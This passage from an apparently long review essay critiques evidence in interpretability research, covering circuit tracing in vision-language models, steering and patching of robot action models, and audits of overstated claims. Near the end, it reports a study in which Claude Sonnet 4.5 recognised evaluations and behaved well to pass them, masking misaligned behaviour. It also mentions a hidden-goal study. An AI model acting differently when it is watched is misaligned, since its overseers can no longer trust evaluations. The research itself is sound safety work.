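The experiment resembles the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result matches the content of the inserted features, which would be unlikely if the intervention had only disrupted the model. This match is good evidence that those features can influence which planet the patched model names.

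### Does the Mars patch prove the circuit?

The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that the framework "proves these circuits are causal and controllable". The experiments do not support a claim that strong. All the interventions were on a replacement model, in which transcoders stood in for Gemma's MLPs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the replacement model's output matches Gemma's, so it is unclear how far the result applies to Gemma.

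They also judged the changes in output by inspection. The Mars example has no success rate across many pairs of pictures, no comparison with random features, and no measure of how much of the behaviour is reproduced by the circuit they drew. People selected the features and decided which belonged together, so a second group might draw a different circuit from the same graph. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of human work makes quantitative evaluation difficult. They studied only one model, and suspect that its encoder and its two-way attention between image tokens may have complicated the tracing.

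A more convincing test would repeat the planet swap in the unmodified Gemma, using pictures that were not used to choose the features, and count how often the answer changes to the intended planet. As a control, it would activate the same number of randomly chosen features equally strongly. Testing the circuit as a whole would also require removing everything outside it, as Nikankin did.

### The hand with six fingers

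Yang and colleagues also traced an error. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5 and scored 6 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph contained a route from the picture, through visual features for a hand and the number five, to the answer. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting.

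This plausibly explains the answer 5, but it is less clear why 6 received no support. Yang and colleagues describe visual features for "6" as suppressed in the main text, but report in the appendix that they could not find any feature for six or for six objects in the graph. Such a feature may be missing because the model does not compute it, the transcoder failed to learn it, or pruning removed it. They suggest that the encoder may not represent the extra finger strongly enough, or that the language model may ignore it. For this error, they report no intervention that could separate these possibilities, such as suppressing the features for five and checking whether the model's next choice was 6.

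Counting did not fail everywhere. In an addition problem, the researchers found features that responded to objects in groups of three, but they could not always tell whether a feature helped calculate the answer or only represented the result. The same uncertainty applies to the planet example, where inserting an Earth feature could influence the output even if that feature plays no part in recognising the picture.

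### Distractor pictures and hallucinations

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues returned to the same Gemma model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026). They compared transcoders with SAEs for finding the parts of a picture that affect a given word in a caption. For each method, they estimated the influence of every image patch, removed the ten most influential, and measured how far the word's probability fell. In their examples, the patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better, and removing them lowered its probability more. They showed this on individual pictures instead of averaging over a large test set, so it is unclear how general the advantage is.

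To check that the method did not always find something important in a picture, Damianos and colleagues paired irrelevant pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-ranked patches then had almost no effect on the answer. This distractor control confirms that the picture was irrelevant, but it is a weak test of the ranking, because removing any ten patches should have little effect if the answer does not depend on the picture. The circuit traces are more informative because they showed very few connections between the distractor picture and the answer, when a poor tracing method could have produced many.

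They then tested whether the shape of a graph can be used to detect a hallucination, meaning an answer that the picture does not support. They used 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of these answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They gave a simple classifier five measurements of each graph, but not the text of the answers. The measurements included how far the graph's paths reached across the tokens and how concentrated the activity was in a few features.

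The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the study's random baseline. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The graphs therefore contain some information about errors, but a monitor based on this classifier would make many mistakes.

The signal is also observational. Hallucinated answers had shorter average distances between connected tokens (64.5 positions, compared with 69.6), but nothing shows that a shorter distance causes the error. Differences in question length or type might produce the same pattern. Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and plan to look for interventions that reduce hallucinations.

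Their study also raises doubts about the feature labels. Only 4 of 40,960 features were active for just one word, while 45 were active for every word tested. Requiring a feature to be active for just one word is probably too strict, because a good feature for dogs should be active on both "dog" and "puppy". But more than half of the features were active for between 21 and 100 different words, and we cannot safely assume that each of these has a single meaning.

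### Does the model see the extra leg?

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studies errors like the six-finger one and tries to distinguish a failure to pass on what is in the picture from a failure to use it. Three small models almost always wrongly answered questions about animals with an altered number of legs. The researchers trained another network to redraw each picture from the activations of its image tokens in the language model's last layer.

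This network was trained only on ordinary pictures, so it had no examples that could teach it to add a leg. Human judges counted the legs in its drawings and found the unusual number in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the model. Information about the extra leg had therefore passed through the encoder and was still present at the end of the language model, even though the answer did not reflect it.

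This makes a faulty encoder a less plausible explanation for the six-finger error, but it does not settle that case, because the experiment involved legs and other models, including a newer version of Gemma. Like a probe, the redrawing network shows which information someone can recover from the activations, not which information reached the question tokens. The information may be present in a form that the rest of the model cannot easily use.

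For their patching experiment, Li and colleagues kept the picture and question the same and changed only the instruction. One version told the model to consider only the image, and the other told it to ignore the image and answer from general knowledge. The correct answers under the two instructions had to differ, as with a picture of a watermelon with a red rind. A model passed only if it preferred the right answer under both instructions.

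Unmodified models passed too rarely for patching to be useful, so the researchers first fine-tuned six models to follow the instructions. They then copied attention outputs at the last token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In all six models, a band of neighbouring layers produced most of the effect, at a depth that varied by model. The widest band covered 12 layers.

They also learned a single direction in each fine-tuned model's activations and used it to steer the original model, this time without any instruction about the image.

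| Model and intervention | Questions answered correctly both ways |
|---|---|
| Original model with instructions | 14.7% |
| Original model steered in a random direction | 5.9% |
| Original model steered in the learned direction | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned model with instructions | 52.7% |

The random-direction control shows that steering at these layers does not help unless the direction is right. But, as with other steering, the original model may not normally use the learned direction. Li and colleagues do not claim that the original models were already controllable in this way. Fine-tuning may also have changed where the model makes the choice.

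The experiment changes only the words, which avoids the difficulty of matching pictures. However, patching then locates the effect of the instruction rather than the components that count legs or recognise an unusual colour.

A comparison with text shows how much the picture contributes to the failure. The original models followed the unusual fact 73.9% of the time when a sentence stated it and 45.7% of the time when a picture showed it. They ignored the sentence and the picture about equally well (69.5% and 68.9%). Some gap is unsurprising because a direct statement is easier to use than a picture, but the models also had more trouble using the picture than ignoring it.

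### Dating the case

Lin and colleagues cite a May 2020 study by Cao and colleagues that identified attention heads specialised in connecting images and text. If this study counts as the observation, the first lag is about three years, ending with Palit's causal tracing of BLIP in 2023. The second lag, also measured from May 2020, is 61 months, ending in June 2025, when Nikankin and colleagues gave a component-level account by publishing circuits for five tasks.

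Cao's study predates the current design, which uses a large language model to understand pictures. Lin and colleagues describe Frozen, from 2021, as one of the first models of this kind. If the observation must come from a model that generates text, Palit's study could provide both the observation and the intervention. The first lag would then be zero and the second about two years.

The end date depends on what counts as an account of the components. If labelled features are enough, the end date is February 2026, with Yang and colleagues, 69 months after Cao's study. The date remains open if the account must include both labelled parts and a measured test of the whole circuit in the original model.

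## Vision-language-action models for robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements instead of words. Developers usually start with a trained vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, represents each movement as seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate network, called an action expert, that uses activations from the vision-language model to turn random noise into a sequence of 50 movements. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the model runs again.

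A single movement is hard to score because many movements can lead to a successful grasp. Researchers therefore let the robot make a complete attempt, called an episode or rollout, and record whether it finishes the task. The success rate over many episodes replaces the probability of a word as the measure. However, a robot that reaches for the wrong object and one that never moves both score zero, so the more informative studies also record where the arm went. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks.

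### Steering speed and height

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) studied neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and converting that direction into word scores shows which words the neuron promotes. In π0, the predecessor of π0.5, these lists of words had a recognisable theme about as often as in the vision-language model it was built from, so training on robot movements had not erased the themes.

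To test whether the themes affect movement, the researchers picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with words suggesting "fast" or "slow" and fixed their activations at a chosen value. In simulation, fixing the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's arm move 27.73% further on average than fixing the "slow" ones.

They also steered a version of π0 on a real arm, with ten episodes per condition. Steering the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, but steering the "high" neurons had little effect. Randomly chosen neurons also made little difference, which suggests the word lists are informative. The speed test on this arm is weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated the steered movements but had the robot carry out only the unsteered ones. The test shows that "slow" neurons shorten the next movement the model outputs, but not how the robot would behave over a whole slowed episode.

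### Replaying one task during another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) extended activation patching to whole episodes. They recorded a model's activations while it successfully carried out task A. They then gave it task B in a different scene and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. The robot should look for task A's object in the new scene if the activations represented that object, or move its arm to where the object had been in the old scene if they represented a location.

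They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting movements with those the model normally makes in each task. For example, similarities of 0.9 to task A and 0.3 to task B give a difference of 0.6 in favour of A. They treated differences of 0.05 or less as near-ties.

| Model | Episodes | Task B completed | Closer to task A, without near-ties | Closer to task A, with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
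| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | Not given |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The low success rates on task B are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any large disturbance can make a robot fail. In a control with π0.5, random directions of the same size also cut success, from 95% to 30% on one group of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another. But with random directions, the movements were closer to task A in only 45.5% of cases, about chance, so the content of the recording determined where the arm went.

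The 99.6% for π0.5 is still less surprising than it looks, because Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at all 50 movement positions. The model calculates its movements from the last layer, so the injection comes close to replaying the movements from task A.

On a real arm, injecting the recorded activations made π0.5 carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 episodes in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none without injection. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded location in all 50 trials with injection, which suggests that the recording contains location information. Without injection, the arm went to the object's new location.

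The late activations therefore seem to encode a place rather than an object. Grant and colleagues also use this result to explain why VLA models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. In a benchmark they cite, π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after such changes. The explanation is plausible, but the injection doesn't show that π0.5 normally ignores where objects are. Its behaviour on the real arm without injection suggests that it can adjust to their positions.

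### Does the robot use the instruction?

Probes on the late layers of all five VLA models identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. A probe can't show whether the robot acts on that information, so the researchers also changed the prompts and measured success.

The fuller version of a paper by Grant and colleagues, with six models and more than 420,000 episodes, does not support a claim as strong as the one in their ICLR conference abstract, that "vision completely dominates language". The abstract covered three models and more than 25,000 episodes, in which robots succeeded about as often with an empty prompt as with the right one. In the fuller version, removing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO's object tasks and from 92.6% to 5.8% on its goal tasks, where one scene allows several different goals. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a version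 of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, fell only from 100% to 96.0% on the object tasks, but from 98.0% to 12.0% on the goal tasks.

Grant and colleagues now conclude that most of the models rely mainly on vision when the scene reveals the task, and need language when it does not. Even when a model uses the instruction, it may not understand it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

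In another experiment, the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to the activations at an early layer of π0.5's vision-language model. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. This gives better evidence for a causal role of language than overwriting the last layers does, because the rest of the model still had to turn the goal into movements. However, the researchers calculated the direction from runs in the same scene and did not test whether it could override a competing instruction. A similar edit did not work in OpenVLA-OFT.

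### Changing one word

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 with smaller changes to the instructions than an empty prompt, which is a crude test. They replaced words with synonyms or broader terms, reversed directions such as "left", or named objects that were not in the scene. They also tested removing the instruction. They measured how far the predicted movement was from the recorded one over 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations.

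To find where each change mattered, they used gradients to estimate the effects of patching activations between the original and altered runs, as Marks and colleagues had done for agreement, and then checked selected layers with real patches. By the estimates, reversing a direction had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had about as little effect on GR00T as using a synonym.

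The estimated effects correlate with those measured by real patching at 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of any change, but the effect measured by real patching was negative. Conclusions about π0.5 should therefore rest on the real patches.

The scoring also makes the results hard to interpret. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the model correctly turns right, its movement is further from the recording and is scored as a larger error. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that they measured whether language influences the movement, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly. They ran no episodes, so it is unknown which of these changes would make a robot fail. They also say their results confirm the view that these models are effectively vision-only, which Grant's newer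 figures contradict.

### Features that change at key moments

Words usually provide labels for sparse autoencoder features in language models, but a robot's movements have no such labels. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used events instead. They found key points in the path of the robot's hand, such as a grasp or a release, and grouped similar ones. They then ranked features by how sharply their activation changed at these events and removed the top features one at a time.

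| Where they removed a feature | No removal | Features that change at events | Features most active overall | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The figures are average success rates. In OpenVLA, features that change at events mattered more than features that are simply very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing either kind stopped the robot from completing any task, so ranking features by events had no advantage over ranking them by activity. Removing a feature selected for one task also harmed other tasks about as much. These features are necessary for success, but they may support movement in general rather than a particular event.

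Strengthening features gave a more specific result. Multiplying one feature in the action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and it still completed all 20 trials. But in another task, strengthening a randomly chosen feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm, and the robot completed all 30 trials. A single feature can therefore change how a robot does a task without making it fail, but the experiment does not show that the ranking is needed to find such features.

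### Errors that feed back

Physical outcomes are useful for testing interventions because researchers can measure a bowl's height in centimetres without asking a language model to judge the result, and can repeat a trial often enough to estimate uncertainty. Even 26 successes in 26 trials, as in Grant's test, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 87%.

Each movement changes the model's next camera image, so a small error can grow. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with an autoencoder's reconstruction that explained 99.9% of their variance, and the success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. Each token selects one of 256 values, so a slight error can change which value is selected. In typical failures, the arm almost stopped moving. The camera then kept showing the same scene, so the model received no new information that could get the arm moving again.

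When Grant and colleagues used autoencoders that averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 planned movements, the average lost the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstructions still explained over 95% of the variance.

Interventions can also create internal states that the model never reaches in normal use. At one layer, only 0.4% of the activations Grant's team injected into π0.5 fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary activations. The random-direction control partly addresses this problem, because its activations were at least as unusual but did not reproduce the recorded task. The control can't rule out every side effect, especially after a disturbed arm has knocked an object into a position that never appeared in training.

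### How the target's location reaches the action expert

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) comes closest to a component-level account. It studies π0.5 and two other open models, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, whose action experts can read from every layer of the vision-language model. The researchers replaced what the expert read from one layer at a time and measured the shift in the arm's path. As with the patching score, 0 means no change and 1 means the arm moves as if the instruction had named the other object.

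In MolmoBot, patching layer 24 alone gave a shift of over 0.5, and patching three neighbouring layers gave nearly 0.7. Patching most other single layers had little effect.

To find out what information passes through these layers, the researchers used pairs of scenes with two objects in swapped positions. For example, the target might be an apple on the left, while the patch comes from a run where the target is a banana on the left. Patching what the expert reads hardly changed the arm's path (a shift of at most 0.022), so this information seems to specify the location and not the object. But patching the word "banana" in an early layer sent the arm to the right, where the banana was in the current scene.

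This helps explain Grant's result. Patching late layers transfers a location, while patching early layers can transfer the choice of object, and the model then locates that object. The models therefore represent which object to pick up, but an experiment limited to the last layers would miss this.

The researchers also trained versions of MolmoBot in which the expert could read only the layers they had identified. With three of the 36 connections, the model succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. After equal amounts of further training, a version that kept only layer 24 reached 44.5%, while one that kept only layer 12 reached 17.8%. These results show that the chosen connections are enough for a working robot. They are weaker evidence about how the original model works, since training may have moved information into those layers. On a real robot,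 a restricted version of π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and the original π0.5 in 64.

This account traces information by layer and token but does not identify the attention heads or neurons that combine the object's name with its position. The patches cover only 13 pairs of objects and the first moment of an episode, so they leave out how the robot grasps an object. As of October 2026, no published study appears to give a circuit for a VLA model comparable to the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2.

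### Dating the case

Häon and colleagues published the observation and the intervention together in September 2025, so the first lag is zero. In a preprint first posted in May 2025, Quanyi Li had already changed π0's behaviour by editing its text activations, so the case could start four months earlier. The partial component-level account followed in October 2026, which makes the second lag 13 months, or 17 if counted from Li's preprint. If the account must identify heads or neurons, the second lag has no end date yet.

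Papers now often combine observation and intervention. Häon, Grant and Jin all did so, while the two studies from October 2026 used interventions from the start. Some work is still purely descriptive, such as a September 2026 study, cited by Grant and colleagues, that grouped GR00T's activations by layer without intervening on the task.

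## Do published claims match their evidence?

In both Yang's study of Gemma and Grant's first study of robot models, the abstract claimed more than the evidence supported. Two position papers from 2026 investigated how common such mismatches are.

### Comparing the wording with the method

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues reported a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They classified each claim's method and wording separately, using Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual).

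| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probing, recording SAE features | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Ablation, patching, steering | "mediates", "causally affects" |
| 3 | Causal scrubbing, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

They then calculated

gap = max(0, level of the wording − level of the method)

If a paper trains a probe to detect plural subjects and concludes that the model "encodes" number, the claim scores 3 and the evidence scores 1, so the gap is 2. If a paper ablates a component and concludes that the component "mediates" agreement, the gap is 0.

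Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 (46.5%) had no gap between claim and evidence, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one level and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. In total, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the result. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%. Applied papers had the lowest, 35%, but there were only seven of them.

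Joshi and colleagues call these potential gaps. Many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. The study also scored "may encode" as if it were "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions, the share with a gap fell to 47.0%. Their paper is itself inconsistent about "encodes", since its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while its scoring rules put the verb at level 3.

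A finding can be correct even when there is a gap between the claim and its evidence. One paper in the study claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which its methods could not strictly establish, yet several groups have replicated its results. The wording matters more in other cases, such as saying that a model "stores" a fact where causal tracing finds an effect. This is a gap of one level, and Hase's results show why someone choosing which layer to edit should not take "stores" literally.

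The scores are uncertain because language models assigned them. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with some human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then scored the same claims using the same fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 41.9% of claims when it used those instructions.

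Joshi and colleagues describe 47–54% as the robust range, but it accounts only for different ways of coding conventional phrases. When the choice of annotator is also included, the study supports a range closer to one third to two thirds.

### Validation is not identification

A claim can use the right verb and still not follow from the evidence. In causal inference, a quantity is identified if the evidence and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Lin and Liu argued in May 2026 that interpretability papers rarely state such assumptions, and that they report validation scores instead. Economists who claim a causal effect are expected to state their assumptions so that critics can challenge each one separately.

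For patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. A patch that restores 90% of the logit difference could do so through the model's usual pathway or through a dormant one, as in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built. A higher score would not distinguish the two.

One assumption about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, not just one of several sets that fit the activations equally well. If steering a feature has the expected effect, its direction can influence the output, but another dictionary might split that direction into two features, each of which also steers the model as its label predicts. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues' finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one.

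Lin and Liu examined ten hand-picked papers, including those by Wang, Conmy, Bricken, Templeton and Makelov. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers did not separate validation scores, such as faithfulness, from the causal claims the scores were used to support, and three separated them only in part. The other two did separate them, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

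For a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again recorded no section on identification assumptions, but this adds little evidence, because an abstract would not contain such a section even if the paper did. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

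Agreement was low on some questions. The coders gave the same answer about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 42%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was therefore only

(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

It was 0.43 for substituting validation for identification. Lin and Liu say that neither audit can estimate how common these problems are in the whole literature.

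The first audit also had only one coder, and the paper misdescribes some of the work it criticises. It says that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, although their circuit has 26, and that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, when they used a one-layer model. More importantly, it records no test in Wang's paper that could have counted against the claim. Wang and colleagues never listed their assumptions in one place, but they did test one of the most important with the targeted search for incompleteness, and they reported that the circuit did badly on it.

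Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and number their assumptions. They also want authors to test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could easily turn this into boilerplate. But following the proposal for the IOI circuit would have drawn attention to dormant pathways a year before Makelov and colleagues investigated them.

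### Thousands of explanations for one small network

How many explanations can pass the same test? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, answered this for networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, a logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute it, including these:

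- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

When both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, so the first method returns 0. The second method also returns 0, because neither of its conditions holds. The outputs always match but the intermediate steps differ, so a mechanistic explanation should specify which steps the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues enumerated the network's circuits by deleting parts of it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in each circuit. On average, 535.8 assignments were consistent with a circuit's activations, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

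They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions, the method that Geiger and colleagues used on BERT. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network. The researchers therefore could not determine which algorithm the network used, even with this fairly strict causal test.

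The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because adding one unnecessary connection to a circuit counts as a new circuit, and finding the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a new explanation. But the result for the two algorithms does not depend on the counting method. Choosing the simplest explanation also did not narrow the candidates to one.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same components for many tasks, have fewer such explanations than their size suggests.

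Nobody has directly shown that language models also have many valid circuits for the same behavior. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they searched only its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR network. They acknowledge that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. Nikankin's circuit swaps are some evidence that it persists, since largely different components could perform the same function at the question tokens of a vision-language model.

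Several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give the same predictions from different starting points. The ambiguity is a serious problem only for claims that a network follows one particular algorithm, but many circuit papers make such claims.

### Testing against random networks

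*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions because a standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

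The simplest equivalent for a neural network is to apply the same interpretability method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can reach p < 0.05 without hundreds of runs.

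The paper applies this test to probes that predict sentiment from BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, the probes did much better than random guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. As with Heap's SAE labels, the words in the input already supply much of the information. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

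When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain this information, since the word embeddings already contain much of it. The test shows whether a probe finds more in the trained network than the architecture and input would supply anyway, which claims about learned features usually require.

For large models, the paper suggests controls that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer. Many of the intervention studies already use a control of this kind by comparing a chosen direction with random ones.

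Random baselines rule out results that almost any network would produce, but they do not help researchers choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends using more targeted interventions to narrow the options and reporting all that remain. Nobody can list them all for a language model, so in practice the most one can expect is that researchers describe the alternatives they tested.

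### Judging interpretability by results

Some researchers think complete explanations are the wrong target. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from late 2025, Nanda described how his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes this case in writing and proposes judging research by its success on proxy tasks. These are objective tests on current models that track progress towards a larger goal, such as being able to check whether future models are safe.

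Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers could discover that the original tests were giving a false result without finding a circuit for evaluation awareness.

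Google DeepMind draws a similar lesson from its work on SAEs. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE could reconstruct activations. It improved those scores without learning much about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how low the error had to be. Practical tasks were more informative. For instance, the team had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It now advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a linear probe, and developing new ones only when those fail.

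A proxy task can also test understanding. In one study the team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. Predicting the result of an intervention before running it would also count, so Wang's prediction that repeating the right name would mislead GPT-2 was a small proxy task.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if what produced it persists under new conditions. Two internal explanations may fit the proxy equally well, but only one may hold for the model people eventually care about. They see the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as an example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark can also produce false discoveries if it has no random baseline or estimate of uncertainty.

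Google DeepMind anticipates much of this. It warns that researchers can optimise for a proxy until it no longer tracks the real goal, and gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It also says that a central difficulty in steering against evaluation awareness is ruling out that the changed behaviour is a side effect of the intervention.

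The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much depends on what a study claims. The Sonnet 4.5 result is good evidence that the original 0% could not be trusted, but much weaker evidence that the same method will work on a later model that may represent evaluation awareness differently. ROME's edits did well on CounterFact but failed on reversed sentences, which shows that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

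A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful and that Newton or Darwin could not have justified their work this way. The team prefers work that becomes useful within about ten years, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check. It still treats ambitious reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, but says its progress should be judged by practical results.

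Historical examples do not help much here, because people remember the unguided research that succeeded and forget the rest. The stronger argument for the pragmatic side is its own experience with SAEs, where for months the team learned little from better scores on an internal measure.

### Was it too early to move on to images?

A related disagreement arose in a 2024 forum discussion of Prisma, the open-source library for studying vision models. Its developers said it was crucial to extend interpretability beyond language because leading AI models were becoming multimodal and research on images lagged behind research on text.

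One commenter thought that studying other kinds of model was a reasonable way to diversify the field's research, but objected to calling it "crucial" because mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared the claim to insisting that research on building fusion power plants must cover many countries before anyone had a working plant in one. The commenter thought researchers should check that images pose no extra obstacles, but that the main problem was to show that the methods could work at all.

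Another participant replied that it might be easier to make progress on images. An image model can do something impressive while being far smaller than a comparable language model. Researchers also sometimes know exactly what the output should be, as with an autoencoder that has to reproduce its input, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability for every possible next word. The ready-made concepts we have for language may also mislead researchers. Researchers looked for a circuit for indirect object identification partly because grammar already had a name for it, but a model may rely on categories that have no name.

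The objection was strong in 2024, and later work has only partly answered it. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 was a practical success, but it used steering and did not depend on a detailed account of a mechanism. However, the check the commenter wanted did reveal extra obstacles, such as the difficulty of matching pictures and of labelling features on image tokens. More work on text would not have revealed these obstacles, which is a good reason to have started on images before the methods were fully proven.
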